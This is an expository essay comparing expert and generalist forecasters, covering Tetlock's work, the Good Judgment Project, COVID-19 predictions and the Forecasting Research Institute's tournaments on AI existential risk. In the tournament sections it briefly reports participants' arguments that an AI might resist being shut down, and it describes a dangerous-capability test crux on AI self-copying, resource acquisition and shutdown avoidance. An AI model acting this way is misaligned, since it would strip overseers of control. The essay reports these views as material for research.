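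Field suspects that some sceptics are calm because they have never met the arguments they reject. The remark about computers and their own goals that Naam quoted in 2015 fits this explanation well. But the causation could run the other way, because researchers who already worry about AI have more reason to read about the danger and learn the vocabulary. Safety researchers are the clearest example, since concern presumably drew many of them to the subject. In a sample of 111, ten people who are both worried and well read can produce a good part of a weak correlation.

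Field also randomly assigned his respondents one of four passages: an excerpt from Russell, two other warnings about technology, or a news article about AI that did not mention extinction. If ignorance kept people calm, the warnings should have raised concern more than the news article did. Concern rose slightly, but Field found no significant effect from the readings. A few minutes of reading can do little to offset years of unfamiliarity, so this result counts only modestly against his explanation.

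People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Most respondents did not know the phrase "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what the phrase predicts. Respondents were also unfamiliar with terms outside safety, and 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields, a standard topic in machine learning. People who knew that topic better were more likely to say that AGI is too far away to worry about, with a correlation of 0.28. A sceptic could cite this as proof that technical knowledge makes people less worried, with about as much justification as a worried person has for citing the other figure.

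Public opinion further complicates the first explanation. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey cited by Portfolio, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. In this comparison, the people who know less about AI were more pessimistic. The question covers far more than catastrophe, so the result does not contradict Field's.

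## Specialists and generalists in politics, intelligence and the COVID-19 pandemic

Nobody can yet score a forecast of an AI catastrophe, but forecasts about elections, wars and epidemics can be checked within months or years. Researchers have used these forecasts to test how much specialist knowledge improves predictions, and whether people without it can do as well.

### Tetlock's political experts

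The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' predictions from 1987 to 2003 and published the results in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He and the journalist Dan Gardner summarise the study in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011). Some 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, who all did some forecasting in their work, made about 28,000 predictions. A book review in the Iowa City Public Library's entry for *Superforecasting* puts the number at 82,361, probably because it counts the three probabilities in each prediction separately.

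Jason Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that experts answered each question by dividing ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. Tetlock then measured their calibration and their discrimination, which is how close a forecaster comes to giving 100% to things that happen and 0% to things that do not.

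The average expert did only slightly better than someone who gave all three possible answers the same probability, and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models did much better than any of the people. Experts were no more accurate in their own area than outside it, and years of experience made no difference. About 15% of the events they gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of the events they considered certain did not happen.

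### What the chimpanzee comparison means

Tetlock compared the average expert to a dart-throwing chimpanzee, and people often repeat the line as proof that experts know nothing. The chimpanzee is a figure of speech for equal odds on every answer. A forecaster can know a good deal and still lose to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert always gives 80% to one answer and 10% to each of the others, and that her favourite turns out right half the time. Averaging the squared gaps over the three answers gives:

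Equal odds: (0.44 + 0.11 + 0.11) ÷ 3 = 0.22

Expert when right: (0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01) ÷ 3 = 0.02

Expert when wrong: (0.64 + 0.81 + 0.01) ÷ 3 = 0.49

Her average is about 0.25, worse than the chimpanzee's 0.22, even though she picks the right answer half the time and random guessing would pick it only a third of the time. If she had given her favourite a 50% chance and each of the others 25%, she would have scored 0.21 and beaten the chimpanzee. A forecaster's score can therefore be worse than the chimpanzee's because of overconfidence as much as ignorance.

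The economist Bryan Caplan objects that Tetlock made the test too hard for the experts. The questions were difficult and the answers were all plausible, so forecasters got no credit for ruling out absurd outcomes, such as an economy growing by a million per cent. Tetlock also tested undergraduates at Berkeley, who did far worse than the experts, so the comparison does not mean that anyone's guess is as good as an expert's.

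Gardner and Tetlock claim that extra knowledge stops improving political forecasts at about the level of an attentive reader of a good newspaper. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, who run the research consultancy Arb, reviewed the evidence in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022). When Leech later checked the book, he found that the "dilettantes" in Tetlock's main experiment were experts with doctorates who were forecasting outside their precise area. Tetlock's experiment is therefore good evidence that a specialist on Russia has little advantage over a specialist on Brazil in forecasting Russian politics, but much weaker evidence about people with no training.

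Better forecasters differed from worse ones in how they thought. Tetlock described two styles of thinking, using labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" applied one favourite theory to everything and often called events certain or impossible. "Foxes" combined many sources, spoke in probabilities and changed their minds more readily. When events surprised them, foxes revised their estimates by about 59% of the amount the rules of probability required, and hedgehogs by only 19%. Foxes beat random guessing and sometimes the simple rule, though not by much, while hedgehogs lost to both.

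Foxes did badly at one task, in which Tetlock asked experts to give probabilities to many detailed ways in which Canada might break up or stay together. The probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the foxes' added up to 209% on average, compared with 158% for all the experts. Each detailed story seemed plausible, and the foxes, being open-minded, believed too many of them. Even after they adjusted their figures to add up to 100%, they were no more accurate than the hedgehogs.

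### How the Good Judgment Project found superforecasters

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a forecasting tournament in which five teams answered hundreds of questions about world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, describes its methods in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019).

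The project recruited thousands of volunteers online and scored their forecasts. Each year it named the most accurate 2% "superforecasters" and put them in teams together for the following year. About 70% of them stayed at the top, compared with the roughly 2% expected if luck alone had put them there. The teams may explain part of this, because volunteers who worked in teams were 23% more accurate on average than those who worked alone. But across all the volunteers, accuracy in one year correlated at 0.65 with accuracy in the next, so skill accounted for much of the difference between people.

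Some of this skill can be taught. The project gave randomly selected volunteers about an hour of training on base rates and common biases, and they were more accurate than the other volunteers in all four years. The best forecasters revised their forecasts more often and scored higher on tests of intelligence and political knowledge. Superforecasters are well-informed generalists. Even among the ordinary volunteers, 57% had postgraduate training.

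The organisers mostly chose questions about events less than a year away, with reasonable answers between 10% and 90%. Success at these is only weak evidence that someone can tell a 1% risk from a 5% risk over several decades. Some superforecasters later attempted that task in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

### The claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%

In November 2013 the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius reported, citing a participant in the project, that the top forecasters had performed about 30% better than the average for intelligence analysts "who could read intercepts and other secret data". Others, including some of the project's own researchers, repeated the figure for years.

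The only evidence Leech and Yagudin found was an unpublished 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament for IARPA, and his colleagues. The paper covers 139 questions that both the project's volunteers and the analysts answered. The analysts used an internal prediction market, in which people trade shares that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the group's probability. According to Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), it was one of two crowd-forecasting platforms that the intelligence agencies sponsored between 2010 and 2020. The analysts' market had an average Brier score of 0.23, and the project's best method scored 0.15, about 35% lower.

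Leech and Yagudin objected that the two groups' forecasts had been combined in different ways. The project's best method was not a market. Its volunteers stated probabilities directly, and an algorithm took the most recent ones, gave more weight to people with good records, and then pushed the result towards 0 or 1. Statisticians call this last step extremising. A common formula turns an average probability p into

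pᵃ ÷ (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where a is a number greater than 1. If p is 70% and a is 2, the result is 84%. The reason for doing this is that several people may each lean towards "yes" on different evidence. Together they have stronger grounds than any one of them, but a plain average is no more confident than a typical member.

The project also ran a prediction market for its own volunteers, which did about as well as the analysts' market. In *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), an Institute for Progress article, Leech and Yagudin estimated that the amateurs' advantage in a fair comparison was 10%, which was not statistically significant. A simple average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts, so much of the 35% probably came from the algorithm, although nobody has measured its share. The volunteers also received small payments, which may have made them try harder.

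The paper did not test superforecasters separately either. The algorithm used forecasts from thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters. Leech and Yagudin had missed this and corrected their review after a reader pointed it out. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, confirmed the point and admitted that imprecise language on the company's website had added to the confusion. They have no data on whether any superforecaster was more accurate than any analyst. They also noted that fewer than 20% of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius's article appeared, so his figure may have come from somewhere else.

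Good Judgment's reply included an indirect argument for the superforecasters. In the year after Goldstein's comparison, the project gave superforecasters their own market, which was about as accurate as the algorithm. Since the algorithm had beaten the analysts' market by 35%, a superforecasters' market might have beaten the analysts' market too. This answers part of the objection, because it compares one market with another. But the two results come from different years and questions, and finding no difference between two methods does not prove that they are equally good.

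The analysts may not have been experts on the questions they answered, either. Christian Ruhl, who has co-written a white paper on forecasting in government, commented on the review that a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have used the market to guess the price of the rouble. It is also unclear how the market compares with the agencies' written reports. Stastny and Lehner (2018) claimed that the market was more accurate, based on the probabilities that five outside analysts inferred from the reports. Mandel (2019) disputes this in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*. The outside analysts who were better forecasters also extracted more accurate forecasts from the reports, so the test partly measured their own forecasting skill.

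Secret information sometimes helps a great deal. From early December 2021, US intelligence called the risk of a Russian invasion of Ukraine notable, and later very high. Users of the public forecasting site Metaculus did not put the risk above 50% until mid-February. On 18 February, six days before the invasion, they put the chance of Russian troops entering Kyiv at only 15%.

### What the review concluded

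Leech and Yagudin were 99% confident that top forecasters are more accurate than the general public, and 95% confident that they are more accurate than simple statistical models. They called the claim about the public almost trivial, because people who choose to forecast are more interested in current affairs than average. They found surprisingly few studies comparing forecasters with experts, and most were poor. In some, the experts had aims other than accuracy, and others had too few experts to make a good combined forecast. The best study found that forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well.

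The review took only about two weeks of one person's time, so it may have missed some studies. But Yagudin helps lead a team of professional forecasters, so he had more to gain from the opposite conclusion.

The authors also guessed, with only 40% confidence, that expertise could matter more in complex fields such as machine learning, where forecasters have to understand a trend before they can extend it. They suggested looking for competent machine-learning researchers who enjoy forecasting, instead of relying on generalists.

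### Experts and the public on COVID-19

Epidemics are more like the hazards a new technology might pose than elections are, because technical knowledge plainly bears on them. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts and 2,086 British laypeople to make four predictions for the end of the year (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 2021). The experts were mostly statisticians, mathematical modellers and clinicians, and 19 were epidemiologists. The researchers also looked separately at the 524 laypeople who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test.

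Participants gave a best estimate and then a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true answer. The table shows each group's median estimate and, in brackets, the percentage of the group whose range contained the true answer. If people had judged their own uncertainty well, these percentages would all be about 75%.

| Prediction | Outcome | Experts | Numerate laypeople | All laypeople |
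|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths in 2020 | 75,346 | 30,000 (36%) | 25,000 (16%) | 20,000 (10%) |
| UK infections in 2020 | about 6.4 million | 4 million (40%) | 800,000 (12%) | 250,000 (8%) |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 (42%) | 30 (10%) | 50 (10%) |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 (57%) | 30 (27%) | 40 (20%) |

The experts did better on every question, but their lead varied greatly. On deaths, the typical expert was wrong by a factor of about 2.5, compared with 3.3 for a numerate layperson and 3.8 for laypeople in general. On infections, the factors were about 3, 8 and 26. Laypeople came fairly close to the experts on deaths only because they greatly underestimated how many people would catch the virus and greatly overestimated the share of those people who would die, and these mistakes partly cancelled out.

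The experts' advantage on the death rates may also owe little to foresight. Scientists had already published early estimates of how deadly the virus was, and Recchia and colleagues suggest that the experts knew them. A layperson could have gained most of this advantage by looking up the estimates. The experts' lead was smallest on the number of deaths, which depended more on things nobody knew in April, such as what governments and the public would do.

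The researchers recruited the experts through social media, so they were not necessarily the people who advised the government. Three of the four "outcomes" are estimates based on a fatality rate calculated by scientists at Imperial College London. Asking people for a best guess first tends to make their ranges too narrow, which may have exaggerated the overconfidence in all the groups. These limitations are unlikely to explain such a large gap between the experts and the public.

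Specialists in infectious disease modelling were overconfident too. McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, surveyed such specialists in the United States repeatedly from February to May 2020. Recchia and colleagues describe one of these surveys, in which 18 modellers forecast in mid-March how many cases the United States would have reported by 29 March. For 15 of the 18, the actual count of 139,061 was above their highest estimate. They did better on deaths for the whole year. Their combined range of 195,000 to 1.2 million, which they thought had an 80% chance of being right, contained the official total of 379,705.

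Overconfidence is common among experts but not universal. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 27 studies in which professionals gave ranges that should have contained the truth 90% of the time, but in every study the ranges did so less often. Weather forecasters, who get quick feedback, are well calibrated, which fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Mandel and Barnes examined over 3,500 forecasts from real intelligence reports and found that the analysts had been underconfident, perhaps because they had to answer for their mistakes. Tetlock found that experts who gave more interviews and advised policymakers more often were also more overconfident, so the experts the public hears most may be worse than their colleagues at judging their own uncertainty.

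### Trained forecasters and health professionals

The laypeople in Recchia's survey had no particular practice at forecasting. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* (Sell, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2021) reports a contest that included both practised forecasters and health professionals. From January 2019 to March 2020, 562 volunteers answered 61 questions about 19 diseases, including Ebola, influenza and eventually COVID-19. Just over half were public-health professionals. Another 132 were skilled forecasters, only five of whom worked in public health. Hypermind, a forecasting company, chose these 132 for their record on political and business questions.

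Seven of the ten best forecasters had a background in health, about the same proportion as among all the participants. Five of the ten were Hypermind forecasters, who made up less than a quarter of the participants. Practice at forecasting therefore seems to have helped more than a career in health, though the winner had both, and ten people are too few to be sure.

Leech and Yagudin report a further analysis of this contest, which found that the experienced forecasters were about 3% more accurate than the experts and that people who were both did best. The experts had volunteered for a forecasting contest, so they were probably better at it than most of their colleagues, and the forecasters' lead over typical experts may be larger. Some of the researchers worked for Hypermind, which had an interest in the result. The 3% lead is far smaller than the gap between experts and ordinary laypeople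 on COVID-19. Practised generalists could match the specialists on disease outbreaks, but skill with numbers alone was not enough.

### What averaging adds

In the same contest, combining people's forecasts improved accuracy far more than choosing between experts and generalists. The average participant had a Brier score of 0.466, no better than giving every answer equal odds. A plain average of everyone's forecasts scored 0.331, which only six individuals beat. Combining the forecasts with an algorithm much like the Good Judgment Project's gave a score of 0.245, which no individual beat.

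Averaging works because people's errors partly cancel out. For squared errors the gain is exact:

error of the average forecast = average error of the individuals − spread of their forecasts

where the spread is the average squared distance between each forecast and the group's average. Suppose that two people give 50% and 90% to an event that then happens. Their errors are 0.25 and 0.01, which average 0.13. The average of their forecasts is 70%, with an error of 0.09. The difference, 0.04, is the spread. The average forecast can never score worse than the individuals do on average, and it gains most when they disagree widely.

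In Tetlock's study, the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs. The average of the foxes' forecasts was about as accurate, but it beat only 70% of individual foxes. Hedgehogs gained more from averaging because they made extreme mistakes in opposite directions. A single confident theorist may therefore be a poor guide even when the average forecast of a group with different theories is useful.

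Later studies of epidemics have also found that combined human forecasts do well. *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of COVID-19 transmission, burden, and preventative measures* (Codi, Luk and colleagues, 2022) averaged the forecasts of 404 users of two public forecasting sites and found the result about as accurate on American cases and deaths as a combination of up to 48 computer models. In a small British study, *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, self-declared experts and non-experts did better combined than either group did alone, though this may be partly because the combined crowd was larger.

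Averaging people's estimates cannot remove a mistake that they all share. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* (Munday, Rosello and colleagues, 2025) found that the combined forecast of 15 Ebola specialists during an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo was about as accurate as two mathematical models. But for January 2020 the specialists gave no chance to more than 20 cases in the district of Beni, which then had 22. Recchia and colleagues pooled the ranges that experts and numerate members of the British public gave in April 2020 for the worldwide death rate from COVID-19. The laypeople's error was still more than three times the experts', because most of the laypeople had guessed too high.

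## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: superforecasters and specialists on AI

The contests in which superforecasters became known mostly asked about events less than a year away. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which includes Tetlock, set them a much harder task in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. The 169 participants estimated the chance that AI, nuclear war, disease and other dangers would devastate humanity or wipe it out by 2030, 2050 and 2100. About half were superforecasters and half were specialists, and FRI offered them money to change each other's minds.

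### How the tournament worked

The tournament had 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). Rose Hadshar's earlier write-up of the AI results, done with FRI, reverses the two figures, but this must be a mistake, because her own table shows 88 superforecasters answering the questions about AI. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons and 9 in climate, and 15 studied long-run risks in general. They ranged from well-published AI researchers to graduate students.

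Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. FRI then put the two groups together in mixed teams, and in the last stage participants could also read another team's arguments. Each team summarized the reasons its members had given. Most of the discussion took place in written comments.

Before the tournament, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argued that ordinary forecasting contests suit this subject badly, because feedback is slow and good early signs of the long-run outcome are hard to find. Forecasters also can't be rewarded after the fact for correctly predicting extinction. FRI therefore offered prizes for well-argued explanations, and used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and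 superforecasters would say. More accurate predictions of the others' answers earned higher scores. The reasoning is that if everyone else is trying hard to find the right answer, the best way to predict their answer is to do the same.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) had tested the method on questions with checkable answers. People randomly assigned to predict other people's forecasts were as accurate as people scored on the real outcomes, and both groups did better than a control group with neither incentive. This is good evidence that the method makes people try, but weaker evidence that it works for forecasts about the year 2100, because a group can agree on a wrong answer and its members can predict that answer perfectly.

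### What the two groups predicted

In the tournament, a catastrophe meant an event that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a human population below 5,000. The table shows the median forecasts for AI.

| AI causes | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
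| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is between five and six times the superforecasters', and their median for extinction from AI is about eight times as high. Only about 30 AI experts answered, so a few different recruits could have moved their medians noticeably. The two groups also disagreed about other dangers, though less, and were closest on nuclear war. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) gives the experts' medians for all causes together as 20% for a catastrophe and 6% for extinction, and the superforecasters' as 9% and 1%.

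Most of the disagreement between the superforecasters and the experts was about what would happen after powerful AI existed, and only a small part came from the superforecasters expecting it to arrive later. In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. It defined AGI here as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or that transforms the economy as much as such AI would. The superforecasters who answered raised their estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Assuming AGI by 2070 therefore narrowed the difference from about ninefold to sixfold.

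In the teams' written summaries, participants who gave low figures said that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, that millions of people live in places an AI would have little reason to reach, and that humans would defend themselves. Those who gave high figures said that an AI might want to prevent people from shutting it down, that it could use biological weapons or technologies nobody has invented yet, and that it might need to succeed only once. Few of these points are about machine learning, and a specialist in training neural networks has no special knowledge of, for example, how hard it is to reach remote populations.

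Participants with the best reciprocal scores gave lower estimates. The five AI experts in the top fifth had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, below the 0.38% for superforecasters as a whole. Superforecasters also scored better than experts on average, but Hadshar notes that their whole advantage came from predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were equally good at predicting what experts would say. Superforecasters belong to a fairly small community and have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so their better scores may not be a strong reason to trust the lower figures.

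The smallest numbers in the table deserve little trust. When FRI surveyed members of the public, their typical estimate of extinction risk was about 5% when they answered in percentages, but about 1 in 15 million when they saw examples of rare events and answered in odds. Experts and superforecasters are more used to probabilities and may be less swayed by how the question is asked, but FRI did not run the same comparison on them. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, says in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, that researchers do not know how to get good forecasts of very unlikely events.

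### Why months of argument changed so few minds

If you think someone else is as careful and well informed as you are, their disagreement is a reason to move towards their view. Neither group moved much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely on questions about the distant future, where they would never be shown to be wrong. They point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other participants were.

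This evidence fits their explanation, but it also fits a more innocent one. Someone who sincerely thinks the danger begins once AI surpasses people will give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Overestimating how many people agree with you is stronger evidence for their explanation, though it is a mistake about other people's opinions, not about AI. The superforecasters may also have been looking for confirmation, since they faced the same lack of feedback.

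The tournament's format may also have made persuasion harder. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes at length from an account by Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. He met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he saw only a fraction of the participants. The organisers encouraged people to spread their attention over many of the 59 questions, so they seldom discussed any in depth. (FRI counts 172 questions, presumably because it treats each date separately.) McCluskey's main success was with someone who thought it a great mystery how an AI could understand causes. After he recommended the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, that person began to think the problem might be solvable, but this was one objection of many. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters,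 so many people who might have persuaded others had left.

Another finding makes it less likely that teaching participants more about machine learning would have produced agreement. People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI tended to do the same for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, which knowledge of neural networks cannot explain. Some participants seem to have thought of civilisation as fragile and others as robust, and applied that view to every question.

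### The adversarial collaboration

To find out which of these explanations was right, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a second project in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes how FRI brought together 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" domain experts. The concerned experts were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and by members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to do good by the most effective means and takes AI risk seriously. FRI chose both groups because they disagreed strongly, so their figures do not show what typical experts or forecasters think.

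The participants read, wrote and talked on video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Debate caused little of even this small change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4.

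The result is evidence against the idea that the tournament failed only because of its format. Karger told Rodriguez that he saw no evidence that people would have agreed after 1,000 hours. Nobody has tried that, but if misunderstanding were the main problem, 80 hours should have changed people's views more than it did.

The participants also looked for "cruxes", events that would settle by 2030 and would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. FRI calculated that learning the answer would close about 5% of the gap between the two sides on average. This is less surprising than it sounds, because people's beliefs have to be consistent with what they expect to learn. According to Karger, the sceptics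 gave such a finding about a 1% chance and would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it came. Their estimate if it does not come, x, must then satisfy

0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × x = 0.1%

which gives x ≈ 0.09%. The sceptics therefore expect to stay almost exactly where they are, though the unlikely result would raise their estimate tenfold. The average of 5% hides this. A crux that is a poor bet for ending the quarrel can still be the right thing for an onlooker to watch.

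The two sides nearly agreed about the technology itself. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about how long AI would then take to become far more capable than people at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing every human would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. The concerned group's median forecast for the year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

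The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to at least one very bad outcome from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population or a collapse in human wellbeing. The forecasts were closer partly because this list is much broader than the earlier definition of an existential catastrophe. Even so, the sceptics did not think AI was harmless, despite their earlier forecast of 0.12%.

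These differences came from the groups' choice of base rate. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to species that met a more intelligent one, such as the large mammals that died out when humans reached new continents. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted real demonstrations. Experience in AI research does not show which of these approaches is better.

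### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, answers were known for 38 of the tournament's questions, on subjects including AI, renewable energy and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate overall. The best and worst groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

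Both groups had expected much slower progress in AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual results on three benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
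| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

A reader can use these figures to ask how far to shift trust from one group to the other on the subject of AI progress. On the Olympiad, the experts gave the outcome 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did (8.6 ÷ 2.3). The ratios for the other three lie between 2 and 3.5. If the four results were independent, one could multiply them:

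2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

This would be overwhelming evidence for the experts if the four results were independent, but all four came from the same unexpectedly fast improvement in language models. Someone who underestimated that improvement would get all four wrong. A fair figure is closer to a single ratio of perhaps 3 or 4, which is some evidence for the experts but not enough to settle much.

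Another reason for caution is that the specialists' success on AI may come partly from a general optimism about technology, which happened to be right in a field where progress was fast. They also expected faster progress than superforecasters did on climate technology, where progress was slow and their forecasts were less accurate. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and specialists $3.50. Machines for capturing carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from specialists.

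These misses concern only AI capabilities, the first step toward a catastrophe. A superforecaster who expected a gold medal later than it came may still be right that governments would contain a dangerous system. But the misses weaken any risk estimate that relied on slow progress. McCluskey guessed that different views of how powerful AI would become explained about half of the disagreement over whether it would have a big impact this century. The survey answers about AGI suggest that these views explained a smaller share of the disagreement over extinction.

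Members of the educated public did far worse than either group, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile. As with the COVID-19 predictions, a reader who prefers a personal hunch to either group's forecasts is probably making a mistake, at least about the next few years.

Individual experts and superforecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. FRI explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. Neither rule helps in forecasting an unprecedented event like extinction.

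FRI had hoped that people's short-run accuracy would show whose long-run estimates to believe, but the correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Nobody can therefore defend 3% or 0.38% as the better forecasters' estimate. Forecasting skill may still matter for such questions, since nearly all the participants were far better than the public, and a link is harder to detect among people who are all fairly good. Also, only some of the 38 questions were about AI.

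More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Participants in the tournament stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. FRI has since set up a larger project, LEAP, which asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public for new forecasts roughly every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) presents the project's design. At its launch the panel had 339 experts (76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy), 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Not everyone answers every survey. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), on AI in science, had replies from 277 experts,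 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

LEAP avoids some of the tournament's weaknesses. Roughly 30 experts gave the tournament's AI figures, while LEAP has more than ten times as many, and FRI did not recruit them mainly from people who study catastrophes. But its questions are mostly about the progress of AI and its effects on work, science and daily life. FRI usually studies catastrophic risks in separate projects, so LEAP has not replaced the tournament's comparison between 3% and 0.38%.

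In the first three waves, experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts on most questions. Where they differed, the experts usually expected more progress. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of comparisons. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of working hours in the United States in 2030, compared with 10% for the public. Experts expected driverless cars to provide 20% of ride-hailing trips that year, and the public expected 12%. Twenty-three percent of experts expected AI to master FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030, compared with 6% of the public. The public's pessimism about AI, which opinion polls have also found, evidently does not come from expecting faster progress than experts do.

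FRI also looked for differences between types of expert, since people often assume that economists doubt the power of AI and that industry staff exaggerate it. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20. Individual experts disagreed widely, but knowing someone's profession was little help in guessing what they would predict. (FRI had to reword one result about fast and slow scenarios after an outside blogger showed that it had reported predictions about the panel's future votes as probabilities.)

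By 2026 the superforecasters no longer seemed to expect AGI later than the experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts for AGI, demandingly defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that it existed. Among those who assumed that it would arrive by then, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. In the survey after the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster had given only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The definitions and participants differ, so the comparison is inexact, but wording alone is unlikely to explain a shift this large.

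Superforecasters also expected AI to surpass them at forecasting sooner than experts or the public did. FRI's ForecastBench compares the accuracy of AI systems with that of superforecasters in 2024. The median superforecaster expected AI to pass that mark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the public by 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that many superforecasters thought the milestone would mean little, because the test includes many questions about weather, sport and finance, and because testing enough systems will eventually produce one that wins by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in playing down the milestone, but FRI's full report records the same reservations.

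Few of the panel's forecasts have come due, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) concludes from recent benchmark results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. If so, the specialists have repeated their mistake of 2022, when they also underestimated progress, though by less than the superforecasters did.

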